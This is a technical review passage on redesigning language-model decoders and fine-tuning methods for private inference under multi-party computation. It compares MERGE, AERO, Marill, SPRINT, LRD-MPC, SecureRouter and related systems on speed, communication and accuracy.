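Most accuracy results so far come from encoder models that read an input once and return a label. Das and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed also concentrate on BERT-size encoders. New redesigns, such as the router in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, still target small encoders rather than the model that writes the answer. Chatbots and code generators use decoders, and only a few projects have redesigned a decoder for MPC.

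### One run per token

A decoder works in two stages, which *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* calls prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one run and caches every token's keys and values. During decoding, it runs once for each new token and compares that token's query with the cached keys.

The cache avoids repeating most of the arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs. Each run needs the token that the previous one produced, so the runs can't share communication rounds. By CrypTen's figures, softmax over 128 tokens takes 93 rounds, or 1,116 in a 12-layer model. A classifier goes through these rounds once, but a decoder repeats them for each token it writes, so writing 128 tokens takes up to 143,000 rounds.

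Two other operations repeat for every token. To choose the next token, the servers find the highest score in the whole vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so a tournament takes 16 stages and 112 rounds. The servers then look up the chosen token's embedding privately by multiplying with the whole embedding table.

Errors can also build up, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a redesigned model chose the same token as the original 99% of the time, only 28% of its 128-token outputs would match the original's exactly. A different output can be just as good, so researchers either compare the text with reference answers or measure perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Perplexity tests supply the correct preceding text at every step, so they don't measure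 how a model's mistakes affect the tokens that follow.

### MERGE: the output becomes the next input

*MERGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much existing redesigns help with generation. The tests ran GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in CrypTen on sequences of up to 128 tokens, using two V100 GPUs with a 10-gigabit connection.

| Seconds | CrypTen | MPCFormer (2Quad) | MERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
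| Embedding lookups | 321 | 318 | 5 |
| Matrix products | 252 | 253 | 158 |
| Softmax | 455 | 152 | 0 |
| Everything else | 300 | 249 | 9 |
| Total | 1,328 | 973 | 171 |
| Data exchanged | 323 GB | 317 GB | 122 GB |

MPCFormer's redesign made generation only 1.4 times faster, compared with 2.2 times for BERT-base on inputs of the same length. It also reduced the data exchanged by less than 2%. Most of that data is masked weights. Multiplying by a secret matrix with Beaver triples takes 128 bits of communication per weight, and CrypTen repeats this for every token. For GPT-2's embedding table, that comes to about 0.6 GB per token, or 79 GB for 128 tokens, close to the 71 GB that Liang and colleagues measured. Softmax takes a third of the time but accounts for only 1.6 GB of the data, because each run handles one new query.

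MERGE avoids most of the lookups with a technique called embedding resending. A model normally uses the last layer's output vector to score the vocabulary. MERGE also feeds this vector back in as the embedding of the next token. The servers can then start the next run before choosing the token, so they can choose tokens in parallel with later runs.

GPT-2 doesn't work this way without retraining, because its output vectors differ from its embeddings. Liang and colleagues add a loss that increases the cosine similarity between each output vector and the embedding of the correct next token. During training, they also delete random entries of the input embeddings and add noise to the others, so that the model learns to tolerate inexact embeddings. Without this training, GPT-2's output deteriorated abruptly when the average squared error in the embeddings reached about 0.08.

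Embedding resending is better suited to systems that always pick the highest-scoring token than to systems that sample at random. A chatbot often picks at random among several likely tokens, and the next run normally continues from the token it picked. In MERGE, the next run receives the same vector whichever token the servers pick, so the continuation may not fit that token.

MERGE's other change removes softmax altogether. Each attention matrix becomes a constant, which starts as the average of that matrix over the training data. The tenth token therefore always has the same influence on the fiftieth, whatever the two words are. Queries and keys become unnecessary. MERGE also replaces the LayerNorm after attention with a fixed multiplication and addition. No nonlinear function then remains between the value matrix and the first feed-forward matrix, so the owner can multiply the matrices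 in advance. With h for the token vectors, C for the constant attention, M for the merged matrix and W for the second feed-forward matrix, a layer computes

LayerNorm(W · activation(M · C · h + b₁) + b₂).

The second LayerNorm remains because training converged badly without it.

Embedding resending alone makes GPT-2 1.6 times faster and the merged layers alone make it 1.8 times faster, but together they make it 7.75 times faster. Generation then takes about 1.3 seconds per token, compared with about 18 seconds for PrivFormer's decoder on a different system. With 512 tokens, the speed-up over CrypTen rises to 26.5 times.

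### What MERGE loses in quality

Liang and colleagues compare the generated text with reference texts on several measures. BERTScore compares the meanings of words as represented by BERT, while METEOR mainly matches words and word stems.

| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | MPCFormer (2ReLU) | MERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (booking dialogues) | BERTScore | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.898 |
| | METEOR | 0.490 | 0.579 | 0.430 |
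| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | BERTScore | 0.934 | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| | METEOR | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.154 |
| DailyDialog (small talk) | BERTScore | 0.840 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| | METEOR | 0.104 | 0.126 | 0.096 |

Liang and colleagues describe the results as comparable to MPCFormer's, which is fair for BERTScore but not for METEOR. BERTScore has a narrow useful range here. GPT-2 with embedding resending and no retraining produces mostly nonsense, scoring 0.04 on METEOR for MultiWOZ, but its BERTScore is still 0.69. On CommonGen, MERGE's METEOR score is about half the original model's, and either of its two changes alone lowers the original model's score by about a third.

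MPCFormer with 2ReLU scores higher than the original GPT-2 on MultiWOZ, so training differences probably also affect these comparisons. With 2Quad, training did not converge on any of the three tasks, even with layer-by-layer distillation. Causal masking may be one reason. It often uses very negative scores, which can cause the same problem under 2Quad as padding does.

The largest model that Liang and colleagues tested had 391 million parameters, because CrypTen didn't support using several GPUs at once. They estimate that MERGE would make a 20-billion-parameter model at least 5.2 times faster, but they haven't run one. Constant attention also may not be good enough for such a model, because large models can use information from anywhere in a long prompt, which is difficult when the attention pattern doesn't depend on the words.

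### AERO: keeping softmax and removing the rest

*AERO* (2024), by Nandan Kumar Jha and Brandon Reagen, takes the opposite course from MPCFormer. It keeps softmax and removes LayerNorm and GELU, in four steps:

1. Remove every LayerNorm and replace GELU with ReLU.
2. Remove ReLU as well, which leaves softmax as the only nonlinear function, and rescale the feed-forward outputs to keep training stable.
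3. Merge the two feed-forward matrices of each layer into one, which needs an eighth of the arithmetic, and delete the feed-forward part of some of the deeper layers.
4. Add a penalty during training that discourages attention from becoming too even or too concentrated.

Jha and Reagen trained every version from scratch instead of converting an existing model. They used GPT-2 with 12 and 18 layers and the smaller Pythia-70M. One dataset was Python code, with 2.1 billion training tokens and inputs of 128 or 256 tokens. The other was books, with 1.2, 2.4 or 4.8 billion training tokens and inputs of 512. They measured running times with BumbleBee, a two-party system that combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption. For the 12-layer GPT-2 with 128 tokens of code, the results were:

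| Version | Perplexity | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (LayerNorm and GELU) | 2.69 | 25.3 GB | 8.2 min |
| LayerNorm and ReLU | 2.76 | 9.4 GB | 6.1 min |
| ReLU, no LayerNorm | 2.94 | 7.4 GB | 5.8 min |
| Softmax only | 3.50 | 7.0 GB | 5.7 min |
| Merged matrices | 3.48 | 6.4 GB | 4.8 min |
| Merged matrices, with penalty | 3.21 | 6.4 GB | 4.8 min |
| Six feed-forward parts deleted, with penalty | 3.25 | 6.3 GB | 4.2 min |

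The first change, replacing GELU with ReLU, is by far the best tradeoff. It raises perplexity by less than 3% and accounts for 84% of the communication that the merged model saves. Removing ReLU raises perplexity much more and saves little by itself, but it makes it possible to merge the matrices, which saves almost another minute. A later version of *AERO* reports 3.4 times less communication and 1.4 times lower latency with no loss of performance. These figures are for the model with ReLU and no LayerNorm, so keeping ReLU may be the better design.

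The times are for one output token after a full run over the input, so they don't show how fast the model would generate a long answer with a cache. The stated network speed of 100 megabits per second can't be right, since sending 25 GB at that speed would take over half an hour. If the actual speed was 100 megabytes per second, communication would take a larger share of the time on a slower connection, which might increase AERO's speed-up.

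### Longer inputs and more training data

AERO saves less on longer inputs, where the softmax it keeps takes a larger share of the communication. The table compares the original models with the merged, softmax-only versions trained with the penalty.

| Model and data | Original perplexity | AERO perplexity | Communication | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, code, 128 tokens | 2.69 | 3.21 | 3.9 times less | 1.7 |
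| 18 layers, code, 128 tokens | 2.56 | 3.13 | 4.2 times less | 1.8 |
| 12 layers, code, 256 tokens | 2.35 | 2.92 | 2.8 times less | 1.6 |
| 12 layers, books, 512 tokens | 21.29 | 26.55 | 2.1 times less | 1.6 |

AERO's headline figures, a 4.23-fold reduction in communication and a 1.94-fold reduction in latency, come from different models. The communication figure is for an 18-layer model and the latency figure is for a 12-layer model. Both models lack some feed-forward parts.

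Softmax-only models have 19 to 25% higher perplexity than the original models. More training data doesn't close the gap, which on books was 23% with 1.2 billion training tokens and 25% with 4.8 billion. After 4.8 billion tokens, the softmax-only model had a perplexity of 26.55, still worse than the 25.71 that the original reached with 1.2 billion. Matching the original would therefore take more than four times as much training data, if more data can make up for the missing functions at all.

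AERO was nevertheless more stable than an earlier design by He and Hofmann that has no LayerNorm in its layers. Jha and Reagen adapted that design for comparison, and it reached a perplexity of about 4.0 in the 128-token test but failed to train with 18 layers or on 512-token inputs.

### Attention entropy

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, explain why the reduced models are hard to train. It is a workshop version of the AERO study and reports the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence. The explanation uses entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If a token gives weights a₁ to a_T to the T tokens it can see, the entropy is

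E = −(a₁ log a₁ + … + a_T log a_T).

Four equal weights give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17, and putting all the weight on one token gives 0. Averaging the entropy over all input tokens gives one number per head.

For an input of 128 tokens, the last token's attention entropy can be at most log 128, or 4.85. Earlier tokens can attend to fewer others, so a head's average entropy over all tokens can't exceed 3.88. One head in the version with ReLU and no LayerNorm reaches 3.87. It gives nearly equal weight to everything before the current token, so it does little more than average the text so far.

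Jha and Reagen divided the range from zero to the highest entropy they observed into quarters and counted how many of the model's 144 heads fell in each.

| Functions kept besides softmax | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Highest quarter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and GELU | 4% | 88% | 8% | 2.69 |
| LayerNorm and ReLU | 6% | 90% | 3% | 2.76 |
| LayerNorm | 8% | 85% | 7% | 3.38 |
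| GELU | 1% | 41% | 58% | 3.20 |
| ReLU | 3% | 74% | 23% | 2.94 |
| None | 33% | 22% | 45% | training failed |

Without LayerNorm, GELU leaves more than half of the attention heads with very high entropy, mostly in the early layers. Jha and Reagen call this entropic overload and suggest that it wastes the heads, because heads that attend to everything can't specialise. ReLU causes much less entropic overload. When Jha and Reagen let the model learn the activation function's slope for negative inputs, it settled near zero, which makes the function almost identical to ReLU.

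With softmax alone, a third of the heads go to the other extreme, entropy collapse, in which softmax puts almost all the weight on one token. This happens because nothing limits the size of the vectors as they pass through the layers, and large vectors produce large attention scores. In the last few layers, the numbers also soon become too large for the computer to represent.

But entropy doesn't account for all of the lost quality. The model that keeps only LayerNorm has a nearly normal distribution of entropy, yet its perplexity is 3.38, worse than that of the GELU model with 58% of its heads overloaded. Its feed-forward layers are purely linear, so it probably can't compute everything the original can.

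### Preventing collapse and overload

To prevent collapse, Jha and Reagen tried three ways of limiting the feed-forward layers without computing anything nonlinear on private data. Weight normalisation and spectral normalisation, which both restrict the size of the weight matrices, gave perplexities of 3.64 and 3.62. Learned scaling did better, at 3.48. It divides each layer's feed-forward output by a learned number α and multiplies the connection that bypasses it by another, β. The model learned large values of α in the deeper layers, which keeps the feed-forward outputs there small. Training remained stable when Jha and Reagen deleted the six deepest feed-forward layers but failed when they deleted a seventh, so the early ones are still necessary.

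None of these methods prevents overload in the early layers, so the final version changes attention as well. It divides the scores by a learned temperature t before softmax. A temperature below 1 makes attention more concentrated, and one above 1 makes it more even. Each head also learns a target θ between even and concentrated attention, and training adds a penalty when the head's entropy is too far from it:

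penalty = (E − θ log T)² if |E − θ log T| > γ log T, and 0 otherwise.

The margin, set by γ = 0.2, allows heads to differ in entropy. If T = 128 and θ = 0.5, the target entropy is 2.43 and the margin is 0.97. A head with an entropy of 2.9 then gets no penalty, while one with an entropy of 3.8 gets a penalty of 1.89 and one with an entropy of 1.0 gets a penalty of 2.03.

The temperatures and the penalty together lower perplexity from 3.48 to 3.21 in the 128-token test, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The temperatures start at 0.01, which multiplies the scores by 100 and should make attention much more concentrated from the beginning. The penalty has a weight of only 0.00001 in the total loss, but it seems to have some effect, because widening the margin from 0.15 to 0.3 increased the number of heads in the highest quarter from one to nine.

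All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and perplexity is the main measure of quality. Jha and Reagen didn't test whether a softmax-only model can follow examples in a prompt or adapt to new tasks, two of the main reasons to use a large language model.

### Polynomial activations in Llama-2

Few redesigns for MPC target decoders with a billion parameters or more. *Toward Efficient Private Inference*, a practitioner's account from January 2026, describes one such attempt, which tried to put quadratics into the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. This model's feed-forward layers use SwiGLU, which applies a smooth function similar to GELU to one matrix product and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a second matrix product. If a quadratic replaces the smooth function, the output can grow with the cube of the input.

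In the first attempt, the original weights were frozen and compressed to 4 bits, and only small low-rank additions were trained. This is a common way to adapt large models with limited computing resources. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 0.674, compared with 0.756 for the original model. In the next attempt, all the weights were trained.

| Version | Training | Multiple choice | Generated answers |
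|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | – | 0.756 | 0.450 |
| Quadratic, low-rank | small additions only | 0.674 | – |
| Quadratic, full | general web text | 0.706 | 0.501 |
| Quadratic, full | half web text, the rest instructions and Python code | 0.726 | 0.639 |

The account's conclusion that low-rank updates aren't flexible enough for such a large change is plausible, but the full training also dropped the 4-bit compression and used an optimiser chosen to cope with the steepness of quadratics, so several things changed at once. The high score for generated answers is weak evidence that the redesigned model is better than Llama-2, because only the redesigned model was trained on instruction data. Training the original Llama-2 on the same mixture would be a fairer test.

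The account gives no running times under MPC. The redesign replaces only the feed-forward activations, so softmax would still take time on every token. After 10,000 steps of full training, the best version still scores three points below the original on a fairly easy test.

Das and colleagues note that private generation became an explicit research goal in 2026, with several new systems that keep the key-value cache encrypted. The largest model in their review has 13 billion parameters. They estimate that with current methods, a model with about 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours of computation for each token, plus terabytes of communication for the initial setup.

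## Can less of the model be run under multi-party computation?

Replacing softmax and GELU speeds up individual steps but leaves the network as large as before, so matrix products take up most of the remaining time. Several newer designs do less work under MPC by using weights that are already public, shrinking the weight matrices, or sending easy inputs to a smaller network.

### Public weights and frozen layers

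Many companies fine-tune an open-weights language model, such as Llama, on their own data instead of training one from scratch. The original weights are public, but ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them, so the company must protect the whole network. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Marill, a fine-tuning method that keeps part of the network public and out of the secure computation.

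Wang and colleagues found that making the weights public saves little by itself, because the input must stay in shares through every softmax and activation function. Marill avoids this by having the client, which already knows the input, run the public layers without cryptography. This works only up to the first private weight, because every later result depends on both that weight and the input and so must stay in shares.

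Marill's main change, layer freezing, therefore restricts fine-tuning to the top layers. The client downloads the lower layers, runs its prompt through them on its own machine and enters the resulting hidden states into the protocol as shares. Only the top layers run under MPC. With 13 of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers private, the secure part of the run is about twice as fast, and with 4 private it is about six times as fast when processing a prompt.

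The client also looks up the embeddings itself, which avoids the slow private lookups. During generation, the protocol reveals each new token to the client, who runs it through the lower layers before the next secure run. Running these layers locally reduces the client's total work if it is one of the computing parties. Even SIGMA, which Rathee and colleagues consider the most efficient protocol, takes 73 times as long as ordinary inference, so each layer moved out of MPC saves the client far more work than it adds. A client that leaves the secure computation to separate servers would do more work than before.

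Layer freezing doesn't weaken privacy against semi-honest parties. The client's local computation uses only its own prompt and public weights, so it reveals nothing about the private weights, and the server receives no messages outside the secure protocol. A malicious client could enter a hidden state that no text would produce, to try to learn about the private weights from the output. Rathee and colleagues propose to prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the hidden state comes from real text without revealing the text.

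Marill also fixes the network's structure without using the training data. Searches such as MPCViT's use that data to choose the structure, and since MPC doesn't hide the structure, the structure can leak some information about the data.

### Fewer multiplications and fewer heads

Marill's second change uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. Owners normally merge AB into W after training, which would make the whole matrix private. Marill keeps them separate and computes

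XW + (XA)B.

The parties can compute the first term without exchanging messages because W is public. If W has 3,200 rows and columns and A has 64 columns, the second term takes 409,600 multiplications per token instead of 10.24 million, a 25-fold reduction. The softmaxes and activation functions must still be run under multi-party computation.

Head merging, the third change, reduces the work in softmax. With h heads and b tokens, a layer has b²h scores, however long the query and key vectors are. Marill joins the queries, keys and values of m heads end to end, which adds their scores together:

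softmax((Q₁K₁ᵀ + … + Q_mK_mᵀ)/√(md)) · (V₁, …, V_m).

Marill merges every m attention heads into one. The network keeps all its weights and does as many multiplications as before, but the number of scores that go through softmax falls by a factor of m. The merged heads must all attend to the same tokens, so Marill merges heads with similar attention patterns. With every four heads merged this way, a model solved 57.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval. It solved 50.0% when neighbouring heads were merged regardless of similarity, and 49.4% when three quarters of the heads were deleted.

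### What Marill gains and loses

Distillation recovers much of the lost quality. The teacher is the same base model with all its weights fine-tuned. For layer freezing and LoRA, the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities and from the correct next tokens. Head merging also needs an earlier stage, modelled on MPCFormer's, in which the student learns to match the teacher's attention outputs and hidden states in the private layers.

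Rathee and colleagues tested chat and German-to-English translation with OpenLLaMA-3B, and programming with the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder. Layer freezing kept 93 to 100% of the fully fine-tuned model's score, and LoRA kept over 95%. Head merging kept 92 to 95% on translation and programming but only 87% on chat.

The best single change besides layer freezing depends on the protocol and on whether the model is reading the prompt or generating:

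| Protocol | Input length | Reading the prompt | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, no helper | 64 tokens | 4.9× (LoRA) | 2.2× (LoRA) |
| Three parties, or two with a dealer | 2,048 tokens | 2.1–2.4× (head merging) | 1.8–1.9× (LoRA) |

Freezing half the layers roughly doubles these gains, and the combinations run 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than a fully fine-tuned model. The highest figure almost certainly comes from LoRA with layer freezing in the two-party setting. That combination sometimes made the model much worse at chat and programming, so an owner may have to accept a smaller speed-up. All the tests used a fast local network with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds.

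### Adding MPC-friendly functions

Marill can also use the replacement functions from earlier redesigns. Rathee and colleagues first tested the functions separately on HumanEval, where the fully fine-tuned model solved 61.0% of the problems. Replacing the activation function with Quad reduced the score to 31.7%. Plain ReLU kept it at 61.0% but made the model at most 10% more efficient. With 2Quad in place of softmax, training diverged and the model solved none of the problems, much as in MERGE's tests on GPT-2. Only 2ReLU gave a substantial speed-up while keeping accuracy good.

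| Version | Problems solved | Speed-up | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 61.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2ReLU | 59.8% | about 2 | about 2 |
| Four heads merged into one | 57.9% | 2.25 | 2.7 |
| Merged heads and 2ReLU | 54.9% | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Half the layers frozen, merged heads | 55.5% | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Half the layers frozen, merged heads and 2ReLU | 56.7% | 6.9 | 8.5 |

(The speed-ups are for reading a prompt, averaged over the two settings with a helper.)

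The last version solves only two more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the one without 2ReLU. The overall result is encouraging for decoders, because a redesign with public layers, fewer heads and a simpler softmax keeps 93% of the original score and runs almost seven times faster.

*CryptPEFT* goes further in separating public from private weights. It lets data flow only from the public network to the adapter, so the entire public network can run without cryptography. Ordinary adapters such as LoRA sit inside the network and feed their output back into the public layers, so those layers have to run under MPC too. Decrypting the output to avoid this would leak information. CryptPEFT's adapter has its own attention mechanism without softmax, and an automated search chooses its structure using the measured overhead of each operation under MPC.

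On five image datasets, CryptPEFT was on average 20.6 times faster than fine-tuning only the last layer of the same vision Transformer, and 0.83 percentage points more accurate. The simulated network had a bandwidth of 400 megabits per second and a delay of 4 milliseconds. CryptPEFT took 2.26 seconds to classify a CIFAR-100 image and was 85.5% accurate on that dataset. These results suggest that a small private part can be enough when the public features already suit the task, but the experiments didn't include language models.

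### SPRINT: a private adapter of about one per cent

MPC hides a model's weights, but the model can still memorise its training data and reveal some of it in its answers. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) combines MPC with differential privacy to protect both the weights and the training data. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one training record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability δ. The owner achieves this by limiting each record's influence on training and adding random noise. SPRINT uses ε = 8, as does other work on private fine-tuning, but the formal guarantee is loose because e⁸ is about 3,000.

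The noise does more damage when training changes more weights, so SPRINT trains very few. It uses a variant of LoRA called FALoRA, in which A keeps its random starting values and only B and the final classifier are trained. A then contains no information about the training data and can be public as well. The two servers compute XW and XA without exchanging messages, and only the product with B needs a secure multiplication. About 99% of the model's parameters stay public.

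In RoBERTa-base, this reduces the data exchanged for matrix products from 1.43 GB to 0.02 GB and their running time on a LAN from 10.4 to 2.3 seconds. Ordinary unmerged LoRA takes 4.0 seconds and twice as many rounds, because it needs two secure multiplications in a row.

Unlike Marill's layer freezing, SPRINT puts adapters throughout the network, so all the softmaxes, GELUs and LayerNorms remain under MPC. To avoid the search for the maximum in softmax, it first caps every score x at a threshold K:

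SoftCap(x) = K · tanh(x/K).

With K = 50, a score of 5 barely changes, while a score of 100 becomes 48.2. No capped score can exceed K, so the servers subtract K before the exponential instead of finding the true maximum. Even with the added work of the tanh, capping roughly halves the model's total running time compared with a softmax that finds the maximum.

The published formula should run into the range problem that Wang and colleagues described. With 16 fractional bits, numbers much smaller than e⁻¹¹ round to zero. If the highest score is 10, subtracting 50 leaves exponentials of e⁻⁴⁰ or less, which would all round to zero. SPRINT's accuracy under MPC shows that the working system avoids this, but no step in the published algorithm explains how.

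In LayerNorm, CrypTen's inverse square root fails for variances above about 330, which models trained on the large MNLI and QQP datasets exceed. Dividing the variance by 1,000 and then correcting the result extends the range, but it makes results inaccurate for small variances, which lowered model accuracy by about 10 points. SPRINT therefore computes the inverse square root both ways and uses a hidden comparison to choose the unscaled result for variances up to 100 and the scaled one above that. The inverse square root then takes 1.5 times as long on a WAN, but SPRINT avoids relying on a single fixed scaling constant like SecFormer's.

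### SPRINT's speed and accuracy

The main speed comparison is with Kei and Chow's SHAFT, which also runs on CrypTen.

| Part of the model | SHAFT, LAN | SPRINT, LAN | SHAFT, data | SPRINT, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 10.8 s | 2.7 s | 1.52 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Softmax (with capping) | 17.0 s | 10.3 s | 4.28 GB | 1.98 GB |
| GELU | 17.4 s | 16.1 s | 4.18 GB | 4.36 GB |
| LayerNorm | 2.7 s | 2.9 s | 0.11 GB | 0.07 GB |
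| Whole run | 51.2 s | 32.6 s | 10.46 GB | 6.55 GB |

SPRINT is 1.6 times faster than SHAFT on the LAN but only 1.2 times faster on the two simulated WANs, partly because it needs more rounds (1,813 versus 1,495). Keeping 99% of the weights public saves about 8 of the 51 seconds on the LAN. GELU takes half the remaining time, and public weights can't reduce that.

Accuracy under MPC stays within a point of the same model's accuracy without encryption. Ordinary LoRA trained with differential privacy is a more demanding comparison because it doesn't have to suit MPC.

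| Task | LoRA with differential privacy | SPRINT, unencrypted | SPRINT under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| QNLI | 87.3 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| QQP | 85.7 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

SPRINT loses about five points on MNLI before any encryption. Capano and colleagues suspect they stopped training too early, after 10 passes over the data.

Capano and colleagues also found that only mild approximations work with their training. With MPCFormer's quadratic in place of either softmax or GELU, the model did no better than guessing on SST-2. 2ReLU did better than 2Quad but was still unsuitable. SPRINT instead approximates GELU by a polynomial between −2.7 and 2.7 and uses ReLU outside that range. They conclude that the cruder functions suit distillation but not direct fine-tuning with differential privacy.

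Differential privacy may not be the main reason, however. SPRINT has no teacher, adds noise and trains only about 0.5% of the weights, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. BERT-base still scored 83.3 on SST-2 when Li and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights with Quad and 2Quad, without a teacher or noise, so the lack of distillation alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. A small adapter may be unable to compensate for such a large change in a frozen network, as the low-rank experiment with Llama-2 also suggested. Training all the weights with the same noise would help settle the question.

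### Splitting large matrices

Owners who keep all their weights private can still reduce the number of multiplications. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices, U and V. If W has n rows and o columns, and U has r columns, each token needs r(n + o) multiplications instead of n × o. With r = 256, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix in BERT-large needs half as many multiplications, and a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix needs less than a third as many. LoRA keeps a large public matrix and adds a private product of thin matrices to it, whereas LRD-MPC keeps only the two thin matrices, both private.

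Splitting a matrix in two means the servers have to perform two multiplications in a row instead of one. In the protocols that Tang and colleagues use, each multiplication takes one round and the truncation after it takes another, so the split adds two rounds. In BERT, the smaller matrix products saved about 11.4% of the running time, but the extra communication added back 3.4%.

Two changes recover some of this loss:

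- **Truncation skipping.** The servers don't truncate after the first product. Three fixed-point numbers multiplied together carry a factor of 2^(3f) instead of 2^f, so one truncation at the end removes 2f bits. This takes no longer than removing f bits.
- **Layer concatenation.** The second weight matrix doesn't depend on the input, so the servers can exchange its masked values while they are still computing the first product. They also overlap part of the second product with the remaining communication.

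Skipping a truncation uses up part of the number range. Tang and colleagues use only 5 fractional bits, which leaves plenty of room in a 64-bit number. With CrypTen's usual 16, the intermediate scaling factor would be 2⁴⁸, and values of 32,768 or more would overflow. Skipping also saves no communication under CrypTen's two-party truncation, which needs no messages.

On a network with a bandwidth of 5 gigabits per second and a delay of 35 milliseconds, BERT-large ran 22% faster in CrypTen and 33% faster with a three-party protocol. These gains are in addition to those from MPCFormer's Quad, a faster activation function that the model already used. The linear layers needed 55% fewer Beaver triples, which reduces the work done before the input arrives, and the GPUs used 34% less energy.

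Splitting the matrices without retraining cut BERT-large's accuracy from 96% to below 86%. Skipping truncations lowered it by only another 0.32 points. Earlier work on ordinary networks recovered the lost accuracy by training the low-rank model, so a model's owner should expect to do the same. Tang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a retrained BERT-large, so they haven't shown that the speed gain is possible without a large loss of accuracy.

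### Choosing a model without revealing the choice

Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, leave the largest model intact but use it only for inputs that seem to need it. The pool contains BERT-large, BERT-base and BERT-tiny, which has only 2 layers. For each input, the system works as follows:

1. The client splits its embeddings into shares for two servers.
2. A small neural network, the router, computes a score for each model under MPC.
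3. The servers find the highest score, which gives them the index of the chosen model in shares.
4. They fetch that model's weights by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one item from a collection without revealing which one and without learning the others.
5. The chosen model processes the input under MPC, and the client combines the shares of the result.

The owner trains the router together with the models. The loss rewards correct predictions and penalises slow models according to their measured running time under MPC. Another term encourages the router to use all three models. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the choice of a single model so that the error signal can reach the router.

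The 1.95-fold speed-up is an average over five GLUE tasks, relative to running every input through SecFormer's BERT-large. Average times fell from 37.75 seconds to between 17.2 and 20.6 seconds, depending on the task. Compared with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT-large, the speed-ups on eight tasks range from 1.16 to 1.95. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1.53, but the eight figures average 1.41. Scores on six tasks fall by less than half a point or improve slightly, while scores fall by 1.3 points on STS-B and 4.3 on CoLA.

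Zhang and colleagues projected these speed-ups by timing each model and counting how often the router chose it. On RTE, the router sent 17% of inputs to BERT-tiny, 28% to BERT-base and 55% to BERT-large, which gives an average of 134 seconds instead of 200. Their formula has no separate term for fetching the weights. BERT-large has about 340 million parameters, or 2.7 GB at 64 bits each, so fetching them could add significant time. Inputs sent to BERT-large also take slightly longer than before because the router has to run first.

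The running time probably also reveals the choice of model. BERT-tiny takes about 4 seconds and exchanges 1.9 GB, while BERT-large takes 200 seconds and exchanges 156 GB. Oblivious transfer hides which weights the servers fetched, but they can see how much work follows. MPC doesn't hide the dimensions of the matrices either, as Tang and colleagues point out. The servers could therefore learn the router's estimate of how difficult each input is. Making every input take as long as BERT-large would hide this but remove the speed-up.

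### What the owner must reveal and retrain

The four designs suit owners in different situations:

| Design | Public | Private | Training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marill | Base weights, in the frozen layers or alongside LoRA | Fine-tuned top layers or LoRA matrices | Fine-tune a teacher, then distil the modified model from it |
| SPRINT | Base weights and the random half of each adapter | The other half and the classifier | Train the adapter and classifier with noise |
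| LRD-MPC | Matrix sizes, including the rank | All weights | None to run it, but probably the whole network to recover accuracy |
| SecureRouter | Structures of the router and models | All weights | Train the router and the pool of models together |

A company that trained its model from scratch can use matrix splitting or routing, but the public-weight designs help it only if it publishes part of the model. For a company that starts from an open model, Marill offers the largest measured savings on generative tasks. SPRINT is the only one of the four that also limits what the model's answers can reveal about its training data.

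A small private part may also be easier to copy. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VeilTune* for private fine-tuning, where one party supplies the training data and another owns a LoRA adapter for a public RoBERTa-large. Some existing protocols show the data owner the hidden states that the adapter produces. Using the hidden states from a single batch of 32 examples, the data owner could build a copy that agreed with the real adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. With final scores alone, agreement was about 94%, and only if the data owner added extra sentences as queries. On three easier tasks, a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed on up to 92.2%, so the copy added little. On RTE, the copy raised agreement from at most 72.4% to between 82.9% and 93.0%.

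VeilTune prevents this by keeping every result that depends on the adapter in shares until training ends. The data owner still runs the lower public layers locally, as in Marill. On SST-2, VeilTune was 3.5 times faster than SecP-Tuning, which reveals scores during training. But keeping intermediate results secret can't protect an adapter from a client who receives the final scores during ordinary use. A client who has the public weights only needs to reconstruct the adapter to copy the model, so an owner should return as little as the task allows, such as a label without its scores.

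## Does a model redesigned for one protocol suit another?

Li and colleagues chose MPCFormer's functions to run efficiently in CrypTen and timed the result only there. Some of their choices should carry over to other systems. Squaring is efficient under every major protocol, and searching for a maximum is slow under most of them. The speed of a comparison varies much more, so ReLU can be a good replacement in one system and a poor one in another.

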